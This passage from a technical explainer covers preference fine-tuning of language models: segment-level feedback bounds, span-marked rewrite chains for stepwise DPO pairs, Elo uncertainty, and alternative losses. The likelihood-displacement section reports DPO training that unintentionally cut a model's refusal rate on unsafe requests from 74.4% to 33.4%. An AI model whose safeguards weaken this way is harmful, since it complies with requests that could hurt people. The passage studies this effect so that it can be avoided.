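Going from one segment to five divides the exponential factor by about 55. Average regret per episode falls only as the inverse square root of the number of episodes, so a learner with one label per episode would need about 3,000 (55²) times as many episodes to reach the same average regret, other things being equal. Using more than five segments helps little, because the $\sqrt{m}$ in the lower bound offsets the shrinking exponential.

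The exponential comes from the shape of $\sigma$, a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. In the hard problems that Du and colleagues construct, a good first action leads to the full reward at every step, and a worse one leads to slightly less. Suppose a good episode earns 10 and a worse one earns 8. With one label per episode, the good episode gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and the worse one 99.97%. The learner sees a thumbs-down only once in thousands of episodes, and a label that comes out the same way 99.995% of the time carries at most 0.0007 bits.

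With five segments, each segment earns 2 in the good episode and 1.6 in the worse one, so its chance of a thumbs-up is 88% in the first and 83% in the second. Several hundred labels are enough to tell these apart. A single label for the whole response also gives little information when the response is very bad. An annotator who rejects a response with ten faults would also reject it with eight, so the learner can't tell from the verdict that removing two faults helped.

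Du and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world with 9 states, 5 actions and 100-step episodes. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell steeply as they increased the number of segments from 1 to 100. The formula is a worst-case bound on how badly yes/no labels can fail, not a forecast. With one segment, its exponential factor in that world is $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, while regret over the whole run could not have exceeded 3 million.

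### Summed scores

With summed scores, the number of segments has almost no effect on regret. Du and colleagues show that regret must grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HK}$ however many segments there are, and one of their algorithms achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with 3 states and 1,000 episodes, regret barely changed as they added segments, falling slightly when there were many.

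Their explanation is that the learner only needs to estimate the total reward of an episode. Splitting the episode into more segments gives more observations, but each one covers fewer steps, and the two effects cancel. A whole-episode score doesn't show how much reward each step earned, but the learner can work that out from many episodes that combine the steps differently, just as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that list only the items and the total.

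Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached a similar conclusion for learning from a fixed dataset. They fit a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, then give these rewards to a standard algorithm for step-level rewards. Having only totals increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in $H$, unlike the exponential increase above.

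Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from totals. Learning from one score per episode requires a number of episodes proportional to $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, against $H^3$ with a score for every step. For 20-step episodes, that is about 20 times as many episodes. This is compatible with the finding that segments barely matter, because the two results assume different noise. Du and colleagues assume that the noise in a total is the sum of small errors at each step, whereas Ren and Xie allow any score between 0 and $H$ that is right on average, so a single score can be much noisier.

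Human ratings probably resemble the noisier kind of label. A score from 1 to 5 for a whole answer is a coarse impression, and a like or dislike on a sentence is close to yes/no feedback.

### Uneven segments and free highlights

Du and colleagues' learner keeps a separate reward for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for text because almost every passage is new. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*. Their learner describes each state and action by a list of known features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, so it can generalise to new situations. Yes/no labels still carry the exponential penalty for long segments, and the number of segments still hardly matters with summed scores.

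They also let the learner choose where to cut each episode before receiving its yes/no labels. In their regret bound, each segment of $\ell$ steps contributes $e^{\ell r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell r_{\max}}$ to a sum, and the bound grows with the square root of that sum. With $r_{\max}$ = 0.5, cutting a 20-step episode into five segments of four steps gives a sum of about 48. Cutting it into one segment of 16 steps and four of one step gives about 3,000, almost all from the long segment, which makes this part of the bound roughly eight times larger.

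In the simulations, equal segment lengths also gave the lowest regret, with either four or six segments. Regret generally rose as the cuts became more uneven, especially when one segment was very long. Liu and colleagues leave open whether uneven cuts are inherently worse or a better algorithm could exploit them.

With free-form highlighting, one annotator might mark a single word and another a whole paragraph, and the unmarked text is often longer than any highlight. This unevenness alone does not make free highlighting worse than marking fixed segments. Annotators choose the boundaries of their highlights based on what is good or bad in the text, so the boundaries are part of the judgement. In Liu and colleagues' model, the learner cuts the text into segments before any label arrives, so the cuts add no new information about the reward.

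The result applies better to what a developer does with the marks afterwards. Treating all the unmarked text as one long approved segment would create the kind of segment that the bound penalises, and the annotator may also not have approved of that text. Splitting the unmarked text into sentences would avoid the length problem. Splitting very long highlights would too, provided the annotator's complaint applies to every part.

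### Comparisons, and rewards that do not add up

None of these learners was a language model, although Wu and colleagues measured gains from finer rewards on two text-generation tasks. The two papers on segments also leave out A/B comparisons, the alternative to span marks. This matters a lot for the exponential result, because comparing responses takes the label off the flat end of the curve, much as cutting the episode into five segments does. Two responses that earn 10 and 8 would both get an almost certain thumbs-up, but in a direct comparison the gap is only 2, so the better one wins 88% of the time.

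Comparisons reach the flat ends of the logistic curve only when one response is far better than the other. Jia and colleagues' bound for learning from A/B rankings contains $e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward, and they consider this dependence inherent to the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can avoid it by choosing which responses to compare. Comparing new responses with those of a weak, fixed model teaches little, because even mediocre ones nearly always win. The paper's method periodically updates the comparison model to the latest version of the model being trained, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards.

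CH-Wang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the same model with the same settings, and their annotators often disagreed about which was better. Most of their comparisons were therefore probably on the steep part of the curve, where a ranking is noisy but still informative. The exponential advantage of segment labels over a single thumbs-up is not evidence that span marks have a similar advantage over rankings.

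The model also assumes that the rewards of the steps add up, so that a good sentence can make up for a bad one. But one dangerous piece of advice can ruin an otherwise excellent answer. Ren and Xie analysed the extreme case, in which an episode succeeds only if every step does. A learner that sees only the final outcome may then need a number of episodes proportional to $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps; $2^H$ is 32 for five steps and about a billion for thirty. If the learner chooses between two actions at random, it almost never gets every step right, so nearly every label is a failure that does not show which step went wrong.

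A trained language model starts from a much better position because most of its sentences are already acceptable. If each sentence independently has a 0.8 probability of being acceptable, about a third of five-sentence answers have no faults, but only about one in 800 thirty-sentence answers do. If a long answer must be free of faults to count as good, marking the faulty sentences would save the learner a great deal of searching.

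Real responses probably fall somewhere between simple addition and all-or-nothing success. The reassuring results about whole-response labels are less trustworthy when the steps are tokens. Jia and colleagues' polynomial guarantee requires the training data to cover the individual situations that a good policy would meet, but not its entire sequences of actions. In a language model, each situation is all the text so far, so covering the situations is almost the same as covering the sequences, and much of the benefit disappears.

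## Rewriting disliked spans into preference pairs

DPO cannot train on a span mark directly, because it needs two whole responses with one labelled better. CH-Wang and colleagues produce the second response by having a language model rewrite the spans the annotator disliked. Each rewrite yields a new version of the response that should be slightly better than the last. These versions form an improvement chain and can serve as winners and losers in preference pairs.

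### From marks to an improvement chain

The rewriter is the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that wrote the response. Its prompt contains the query, the source document, the response with the annotator's likes and dislikes tagged, and the reasons for each mark. At each step the model fixes one disliked span according to the reasons, removes its tag and prints the whole response again. The next step starts from this corrected text, with the remaining dislikes still tagged.

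To keep the steps small, the prompt also tells the model to make each edit about as long as the text it replaces, unless the feedback calls for something else. The model may change neighbouring text where coherence requires it, and it should fix formatting errors such as broken numbering. The prompt shows which spans the annotator liked but doesn't tell the model to preserve them.

CH-Wang and colleagues describe the edits as running from left to right. However, the prompt has the model follow the numbers attached to the dislikes, and according to a note in the appendix, the team randomised those numbers, which would put the edits in random order. With left-to-right editing, the first edit in each chain would nearly always be in the opening of the response, whereas a random order would spread first edits over the whole text.

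An edit-distance check then rejects bad chains. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. The check can detect steps that changed nothing or rewrote far too much, but not steps that replaced one false claim with another.

In response A of the bread example, the annotator disliked "because the cold slows staling" and ticked "factually wrong". If the model corrected only the marked words, the sentence would read "Put the loaf in the fridge, because the cold speeds staling", which is worse than the original. Because the model may also change neighbouring text, it can sensibly repair the sentence, for example to "Keep the loaf out of the fridge, because the cold speeds staling." The chain for A ends after this one step.

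Response B gives a longer chain. Suppose the annotator marks B1 as incomplete, because B never explains why bread goes stale, as well as marking B2 as off-topic. The rewriter might then produce these versions:

| Version of response B | Sentence B1 | Sentence B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Bread starts to go stale within hours of leaving the oven. | People have baked bread for thousands of years, and many cultures treasure it. |
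| After one edit | Bread starts to go stale within hours of leaving the oven, because its starch recrystallises and the crumb turns firm. | People have baked bread for thousands of years, and many cultures treasure it. |
| After two edits | Bread starts to go stale within hours of leaving the oven, because its starch recrystallises and the crumb turns firm. | (deleted) |

The other three sentences stay the same throughout. The final version explains staling, keeps the freezing advice and has no padding, so it is better than both responses the annotator saw.

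Real edits are less tidy, as an example from CH-Wang and colleagues shows. The query concerns a disappointed review of a nacho restaurant, and the original response observes that the reviewer expected generous toppings. The edited version adds that every chip should be well covered and that a poor ratio of topping to chip makes a dish feel incomplete. It is longer and more specific but gives the reader very little information. If the annotator had complained of a lack of depth, an 8-billion-parameter model may not have been able to add much.

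### Four kinds of training pair

CH-Wang and colleagues build four kinds of preference pair from the same annotation. In the bread example, they look like this:

| Kind of pair | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked responses | original B | original A |
| First edit | B after one edit | original B |
| Full rewrite | B after two edits | original B |
| Stepwise | B after one edit | original B |
| Stepwise | B after two edits | B after one edit |

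A first-edit pair uses only the start of the chain, and a full-rewrite pair uses only its two ends, so each response supplies one pair of each kind. Stepwise pairs use every step in the chain, so a response with five disliked spans supplies five. The dataset's 1,303 disliked spans could supply 1,303 stepwise pairs, minus those in rejected chains.

The types of pair also differ in how much the winner and loser have in common. Original A and original B share no sentences. The texts in a full-rewrite pair differ wherever the annotator complained, while those in a stepwise pair differ in only one place. The label on a stepwise pair is therefore the easiest to interpret, since that one edit must be the reason the winner was preferred. But DPO has trouble with nearly identical texts, so the choice of loss is important.

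*StageWell* (2026), a Chinese dataset of supportive conversations, uses narrow edits for the same reason. A language model creates the winner of each DPO pair by improving one named quality of a reply while preserving its meaning and its role in the conversation. If the rewriter could fix everything at once, the winner might have a better tone, more detail or just more words, and the pair would not show which difference made it the winner.

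### Selecting and revising

CH-Wang and colleagues contrast two ways of finding a better response. With A/B rankings, a person picks the best of several responses from the model. The model can then learn to give its better answers more often, but the winner is still a response it produced unaided. Revision uses the person's complaints to create a response that the model might hardly ever have sampled.

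The advantage grows with the number of things a response has to get right. Suppose a good answer must handle five points, and the model handles each one well half the time, independently of the others. A single sample then gets all five right about 3% of the time, and at least one of two samples does so about 6% of the time. If an annotator instead marks every fault in one sample and the rewriter fixes 80% of them, each point is right 90% of the time, and the final version gets all five right about 59% of the time.

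The study's first author, Wang, later named the approach Lamarckian preference tuning in *Aligning Words With More Human Worlds*, a Columbia University doctoral thesis published in May 2026. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that parents pass on improvements they acquire during their lives, whereas natural selection can only favour variants that have already arisen by chance. The comparison fits well because the chain improves a response after the model has produced it, and DPO then trains the improvement into the model.

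No person compares the two versions in a stepwise pair, so the accuracy of its label depends on the rewriter. Revised pairs can also teach the model only about problems that annotators mark. A whole-response ranking can reward an answer for taking a better approach, whereas rewriting the weaker answer span by span would leave its approach unchanged.

### The training experiment

The experiment compared seven models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six further-trained versions of it. CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO with $\beta$ = 0.1 on the different kinds of pair, and chose the learning rate from five values between $2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They tested both the full stepwise set and a downsampled version.

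People then made 263 comparisons between the models' answers to 40 prompts, less than a third of the 840 needed to compare every pair of the seven models once on each prompt. An LLM judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts, exactly enough to cover all 21 pairs once per prompt.

CH-Wang and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, counting a draw as half a win. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale:

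$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the ratings of models $i$ and $j$. Stepwise pairs scored 169 points more than ranked responses, so the exponent is −169/400, or −0.42, and their expected win rate is 1/(1 + 0.38), or about 73%. The table converts the human ratings the same way for the six models relevant to the choice of training pairs.

| Training pairs | Human Elo | Expected win rate against the A/B model |
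|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1383 | 38% |
| Ranked responses (A/B) | 1465 | 50% |
| First edit | 1525 | 59% |
| Full rewrite | 1612 | 70% |
| Stepwise, downsampled | 1620 | 71% |
| Stepwise, all pairs | 1634 | 73% |

The argument for revision predicts this order. The models trained on complete or stepwise revisions are well ahead of the A/B model, and that gap is larger than the one between the A/B model and the model without preference tuning.

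### How certain the ratings are

To estimate uncertainty, CH-Wang and colleagues drew prompts at random with replacement, kept all the comparisons for each one, and refitted the ratings. They repeated this 1,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences between two models' ratings as the confidence interval for that difference. They resampled prompts because judgements about the same prompt are not independent.

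A simpler calculation shows roughly how wide such intervals must be for the human ratings. If $n$ models of similar strength meet each other $m$ times per pairing, the standard error of the gap between two ratings is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n\,m\,I}}, \qquad I = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}\right)^2$$

where $I$ is the information that one comparison gives about a rating gap. With $n$ = 7 and 263 comparisons spread evenly over 21 pairings, $m$ is about 12.5 and the standard error is about 52 points. The 95% margin is then about 100 points either way, and dependence between judgements on the same prompt would widen it.

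By that measure, the 169-point lead over the A/B model is real, but it could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 270 points, which means an expected win rate between 60% and 83%. The A/B model's 82-point lead over the base model is within the margin of error, so these comparisons can't establish that training on the rankings helped.

The differences among the three best models are too small to interpret. Stepwise pairs lead full rewrites by 22 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%, and the lead is not statistically significant. CH-Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that their approach outperforms both A/B rankings and full rewrites, but the human ratings support only the claim about A/B rankings.

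The LLM judge's sample is eleven times larger, and the same formula gives it a margin of about 30 points. The larger sample reduces sampling error but does not correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest, based on the downsampled result, that one mark per response may be enough. But a downsampled pair can come from the middle of a chain, after the rewriter has already fixed other faults that the annotator marked. If annotators marked only one span per response, every chain would have one link and the training set would contain only first-edit pairs. The model trained on those pairs scored 95 points below the downsampled one. That gap is just inside the rough margin, so it doesn't refute the suggestion, but the first-edit model is the closer test and its result is less encouraging. That result may also understate what one mark could do, since an annotator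 allowed only one would presumably choose the worst fault, not whichever the rewriter fixed first.

### What the extra annotation bought

In a footnote, CH-Wang and colleagues credit the 9% of extra annotation time with a rise in Elo from 1612 to 1634. This is the wrong comparison, because 1612 is the score of the full-rewrite model, which also needed the annotators' marks. Using stepwise pairs instead of full rewrites takes no extra annotator time, since both come from the same chains of rewrites.

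The extra 9% can instead be compared with the gap between the A/B model and a model trained on revisions, which is 147 points with full rewrites and 169 with stepwise pairs. This comparison makes marking look far more worthwhile than the footnote suggests, but it assumes that the whole gain comes from the marks. The rewriter also contributed, and the experiment had no arm in which it revised responses without human marks.

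The A/B model may also be a weak baseline. Developers often run supervised fine-tuning before DPO, training the model to reproduce good responses such as the winners of the rankings. The A/B model skipped this stage, so the rankings may have had less effect than they could have. This omission is less serious because the starting model was already tuned to follow instructions, but the gap is so uncertain that even a modest improvement to the baseline would matter.

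The small scale of the experiment matters more. The A/B model learned from 277 pairs, less than 1% of the number of prompts for which Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank responses for InstructGPT. A ranking doesn't show which sentence decided it, so the model has to infer that from many pairs, and 277 are too few for the accidental differences to cancel out. The two responses in a revised pair differ mainly in the disliked spans, so a tiny dataset favours revised pairs. The gap might shrink with 30,000 pairs of each kind, or it might persist because revision produces answers that sampling does not. An experiment of one size cannot show which.

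The amount of training doesn't explain the result. With four pairs per update, one pass through the full stepwise set could take about 325 updates, compared with 69 for the ranked responses. But the full-rewrite model trained on no more pairs than the A/B model and still scored 147 points higher.

CH-Wang and colleagues report 277 annotated responses and 277 A/B pairs, but these counts are hard to reconcile. Annotators marked both responses in every pair, so 277 pairs should have produced 554 marked responses. Also, 277 responses can't form a whole number of pairs, because 277 is odd. If 277 is the number of pairs, the 1,303 disliked spans average 4.7 per pair instead of 4.7 per response. Ten hours of marking would then produce about 370 stepwise pairs, half the number calculated earlier from the reported rate per response. Marking would still produce several times as many training pairs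 as ranking, though the advantage would be smaller.

The results also come from one small model and one type of task, answering demanding questions about a supplied document. CH-Wang and colleagues expect that feedback on tutoring, therapy or social conversation would need different lists of reasons, and they doubt that marking text suits computer code at all. Their rewriter had the document in its prompt, so it could look up many of the facts that an annotator disputed. Without a document, as in the question about bread, it would have to rely on the knowledge that produced the mistake.

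### Can a small model make the repairs?

Building stepwise pairs assumes that the rewriter fixed each fault. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how often that happens. They took 500 difficult prompts with answers from o3, a strong OpenAI model, and had another model plant one error in each answer by swapping cause and effect, dropping a crucial detail, replacing a name or reversing a condition. A language model then tried to improve the damaged answer, with or without simulated user feedback about the error.

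Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size as the one in the span study, fixed 77.9% of the planted errors with feedback and 42.7% without it. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model, fixed 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it. The team also collected 1,000 complaints from real users' conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-8B resolved 53% of those issues with feedback and 26% without it.

The feedback clearly helps, and it helps the small model most, which supports the basic idea of giving a rewriter human marks. But the small model still left about a fifth of the planted errors and nearly half of the real issues unfixed, even after being told about them. At those rates, between 290 and 610 of the 1,303 possible stepwise pairs would have a winner that still contains the fault. Such a pair isn't necessarily harmful, since the new version could be better in another way, but its label is close to a guess.

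The estimate is rough because Llama-3.1-8B is older than Qwen3-8B, and its annotators supplied a location and a reason rather than a remark in conversation. The figures for real users are also less reliable than those for planted errors. A language model judged whether each issue was resolved, and it agreed closely with human checkers on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

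The same study gives a reason to be careful with the LLM judge, which often chose the answer that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which the revision with feedback had fixed the issue and the revision without feedback had not, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. For the small model's revisions, it preferred the repaired answer in 80.9% of the cases with planted errors and 54% of those with real ones, compared with 54.6% and 34% for the larger model's revisions.

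A judge with this blind spot would tend to undervalue a model trained on human marks, because the marks add information about faults that people notice and models miss. A judge could also overvalue such a model by rewarding superficial style changes that the rewriter introduced along with the fix. The 263 human comparisons are therefore better evidence than the 2,898 automatic ones, despite their wider margins of error.

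### People editing the responses themselves

A person can rewrite a faulty passage instead of marking it for a model to repair. The original response and the edited one then form a preference pair, with the edited one preferred. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and other creative prose by three language models. The writers could select any span, replace or delete it, and label the fault with one of seven categories, such as cliché or lack of specific detail. They made 8,035 edits.

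Editing was surprisingly quick. A batch of 25 paragraphs, each about 205 words long, typically took three hours and paid $100. That is about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph, or 50 cents per edit, at a rate of about 63 edits an hour. At the reported rate per response, an hour of marking in the span study yields about 74 disliked spans, or 37 if the 277 items were pairs. Writing a replacement may therefore take little or no more time than marking a fault.

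The comparison favors editing in some ways. Many of the writers' edits changed only a few words, while the average mark in the span study covered 79 words. The writers were also experts working on prose style. Correcting an analysis of a research paper might require looking things up, whereas marking it as vague or unhelpful does not.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much the human rewriting improved the text. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs that they had not edited. The versions were the unedited paragraph, one edited by a writer, and one in which a language model had rewritten the problem spans. Three writers judged each set. The writer-edited version came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 1.99 for the model-edited version and about 2.5 for the unedited one.

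In half of the sets, the model rewrote spans that a writer had located, and in the other half it located the spans itself. The average rank was 1.99 in both cases. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rewriting, not the location of the faults, limited the results. If this also holds for the improvement-chain method, human effort there would be going into the wrong step, since people locate the faults and a small model does the rewriting.

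There are reasons to doubt that it does. The rewriters in that experiment were the large models that had written the paragraphs, and their prompts included 25 examples of expert edits for each category of fault. Those models may have detected clichés easily, but an 8-billion-parameter model may be much worse at detecting that it has misread a document. Unlike clichés, factual errors and answers that miss the point can't be identified from the text alone. The experiment also ranked the edited paragraphs without training a model on them.

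The models were good at simplifying overblown prose and cutting unnecessary explanation from the end of a sentence. They mostly failed when a passage lacked specific detail, because the repair required new material. Several of the reasons in the span study, including "generic or incomplete" and "lacks depth", describe this kind of fault. Stepwise pairs made from spans marked for those reasons are probably the least trustworthy, so a developer with a limited budget could have people write only those repairs.

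The follow-up study, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), trained reward models on pairs in which the edited paragraph is preferred to the original, together with the quality scores that writers gave before and after editing. The best model picked the better text in 74% of 4,729 comparisons drawn from five datasets, while GPT-4o, prompted without examples, did so in 41%. Nine professional writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time.

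In one test, they undid the human edits to a set of paragraphs and reapplied them one at a time, which produced a chain of improvements. The reward model's median score rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale with each edit, although it had been trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. So a model trained on the two ends of a chain can put the versions in between in roughly the right order. This may be why stepwise pairs beat full rewrites by so little in the span study, although a reward model that scores text and a language model that writes it may not learn in the same way.

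In the 2025 study, the team also fine-tuned language models on the writers' edits, generated 20 edited versions of each draft and used the reward model to choose the best. When people ranked three texts from best to worst, the chosen version had an average rank of 1.58, a randomly chosen edit 2.09 and the unedited draft 2.26. A single automatic edit was therefore only slightly better than none, and most of the gain came from choosing among many. An improvement chain could likewise sample several repairs for each mark and keep the best.

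Some people already edit model output as part of their work, for instance in writing assistants and coding tools. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse how to learn from these edits in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. An edit can serve as a preference for the new text over the old, as a demonstration of a good answer, or as a cost based on how much the user changed. The team proved that methods based on these signals have different strengths depending on the users and the data, and a simple combination of them did better than any single one in two test domains. These edits require no paid annotators, but users who fix only what they need will leave other faults in place.

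### Work since the study

There appears to be no independent replication as of December 2026, and it is unclear whether the marked responses are publicly available. A replication would not cost much, because marking and ranking 277 pairs takes about 35 hours at the reported 455 seconds per pair. A larger share of the budget could then go to human comparisons of the finished models.

CH-Wang's thesis is the main follow-up by the original team. It names the method and links the chains to probes, small classifiers that can use a model's internal activity to locate spans with problems such as invented facts or vagueness. With reliable probes, a developer could start a chain without an annotator.

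*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) builds related chains for more than 78,000 queries without human marks, using language models both to refine answers and to judge them. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 3.1-8B fine-tuned on the refined data won 70% of comparisons against the same model tuned on the original data. This figure isn't comparable to the 73% for stepwise pairs, because the opponents and judges differ. The result does show that the gain from revised text doesn't depend entirely on people.

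Another approach compares only the edited span with the text it replaced. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes how to turn each edit to a model's own output into a preference pair whose two sides differ from the point where the model went wrong. In the bread example, both sides would begin with sentences A1 and A2. The winner would continue with the corrected advice about the fridge and the loser with the original advice, and the later sentences would be left out. The paper's main method trains the model on the corrected span alone and leaves a comparison with DPO on such pairs to future work.

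## Choosing a loss for pairs that differ by one edit

For each kind of preference pair, CH-Wang and colleagues trained models with DPO, DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down, and kept the loss that did best on separate validation data. DPO did best only for the ranked responses. APO-down did best for first-edit, full-rewrite and stepwise pairs, so the revision models in the Elo comparison used it. Training with DPO on stepwise pairs could end in "catastrophic degeneration". They give no figures for this collapse, but other studies have measured similar failures and traced some of the causes.

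### What cancels in a one-edit pair

In the bread example, the winner is response A with the fridge sentence A3 corrected to "Keep the loaf out of the fridge, because the cold speeds staling." The loser is the original response A. Sentences A1 and A2 have the same tokens in the same context in both texts, so their contributions to Δ cancel exactly. DPO therefore applies no push to the correct explanation in A1, whereas it would with a ranked pair. This is the main advantage of pairs that differ by one edit.

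Sentences A4 and A5 also have the same words in both versions, but they follow different advice. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the words of A4 may be slightly more likely after the corrected sentence than after the mistaken one. When the edit is near the start of a long response, these small differences can add up over hundreds of later tokens. DPO can then lower its loss by making A4 less likely after the bad advice, without making the bad advice itself less likely. Cutting both texts off after the edited span, as in the pairs that *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* describes, removes this effect.

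The greater danger is that the DPO loss can fall while the winner becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap. Suppose both versions start with a log-probability of −10, and training lowers the winner to −14 and the loser to −20. Then Δ is −4 for the winner and −10 for the loser, a gap of 6. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.6, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.437, even though the winner is now about 55 times less likely than before ($e^4$) and the loser about 22,000 times less likely. The probability that both have lost goes to other texts, about which the pair contains no information.

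### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the winners. This is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the winner, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Training on a preference pair can make the preferred response less likely, even with a single prompt and one-word answers. Razin and colleagues showed this in small models, using a prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

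Their explanation starts from how a model scores the next token. It multiplies its internal state, a list of numbers, entry by entry with another list that belongs to the token, and adds up the products. Training on one pair shifts the state roughly in the direction of the winner's list minus the loser's. As an invented example, let the lists have two entries, one for how strongly a word expresses agreement and one for how mild it is:

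| Word | List | Change in score when the state shifts by (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No (winner) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Never (loser) | (−2, 0) | −2 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +2 |

Subtracting the loser's list from the winner's gives (1, 1). "Never" loses, as intended, but "Yes" gains more than "No", because the subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share and leaves a push towards agreement.

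Something similar happened on a realistic task, in which the team had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each unsafe request twice and labelled refusals as better than compliance. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Several earlier papers had also blamed pairs of similar texts, though, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, they measured similarity in different ways. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement. Their own measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, did:

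$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - S_w \cdot S_w$$

Here $S_w$ is the sum of the model's internal states over all tokens of the winner, $S_l$ is the same sum for the loser, and the dot is the dot product. The team trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more probability the winners lost, while at the lowest scores they gained probability. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores also prevented the drop in refusals.

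The edit-distance result is only partly reassuring for stepwise pairs, because that test used separately written answers rather than versions of one text. The formula gives a score of zero for two identical texts. If the edit only deletes padding, like removing B2 from the bread response, the loser is the longer text, and its extra tokens usually make the score positive. If the edit adds an explanation, as in B1, the score is usually negative. Deletions should therefore carry more risk of displacement than additions. This is a rough inference from the formula, and a developer could check it before training by calculating each pair's score, which takes little compute.

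In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined how degeneration appears in a model's output. They trained models to play a therapist for autistic children without going along with a child's mistakes. A language model created their 912 training pairs by rewriting short replies with as few changes as possible. After DPO, the replies of a 7-billion-parameter model grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens on average, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. They found that DPO had lowered the probability of the end marker at the point where a good reply should stop. It had also shifted the probabilities of tokens shared by the winner and loser far more than their own loss did. A model that is less likely to stop keeps writing and tends to repeat itself, which may be what happened in the span study too.

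### DPO-Positive, APO-zero and APO-down

All three alternatives set a target for the winner itself as well as for the gap. With $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, a negative $r_w$ means the winner has become less likely since training began.

Arka Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. In the form that Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) give in *Rethinking DPO*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)\right]$$

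The extra term is zero while the winner is at least as likely as at the start, and grows once it falls below that level. Pal and colleagues set the weight λ between 5 and 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024). (Papers often shorten the name to DPOP, which is also the abbreviation of a different method in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026).)

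The APO losses come from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. The name refers to fixing, or anchoring, the direction in which each response should move:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(r_l) - \sigma(r_w)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right]$$

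APO-zero makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the loser more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero when the winners are better than what the model already writes, and APO-down when the model already writes better responses than the winners. In the second case, making the winners more likely would harm the model, but the order within each pair is still informative.

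The table gives the losses for the earlier example and for an outcome with the same gap in which the winner gains. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Loss (β = 0.1) | Start: both at −10 | Winner −14, loser −20 | Winner −8, loser −14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 1.620 | 0.437 |
| APO-zero | 0 | −0.132 | −0.149 |
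| APO-down | 0 | −0.244 | −0.096 |

DPO gives the same loss whether the winner's log-probability rises or both responses' log-probabilities fall, as long as the gap between them widens by the same amount. DPO-Positive heavily penalises the second outcome because the winner drops. APO-zero slightly favours the first outcome, while APO-down clearly favours the second.

For one-edit pairs it is just as important what each loss does to the words that the two texts share. The next table gives the direction of the very first training step, which follows from the formulas:

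| Loss | Shared words before the edit | New words in the winner | Replaced words in the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no push | up | down |
| DPO-Positive | no push, then up if the winner has dropped | up | down |
| APO-zero | no push | up | down |
| APO-down | down | no push | down |

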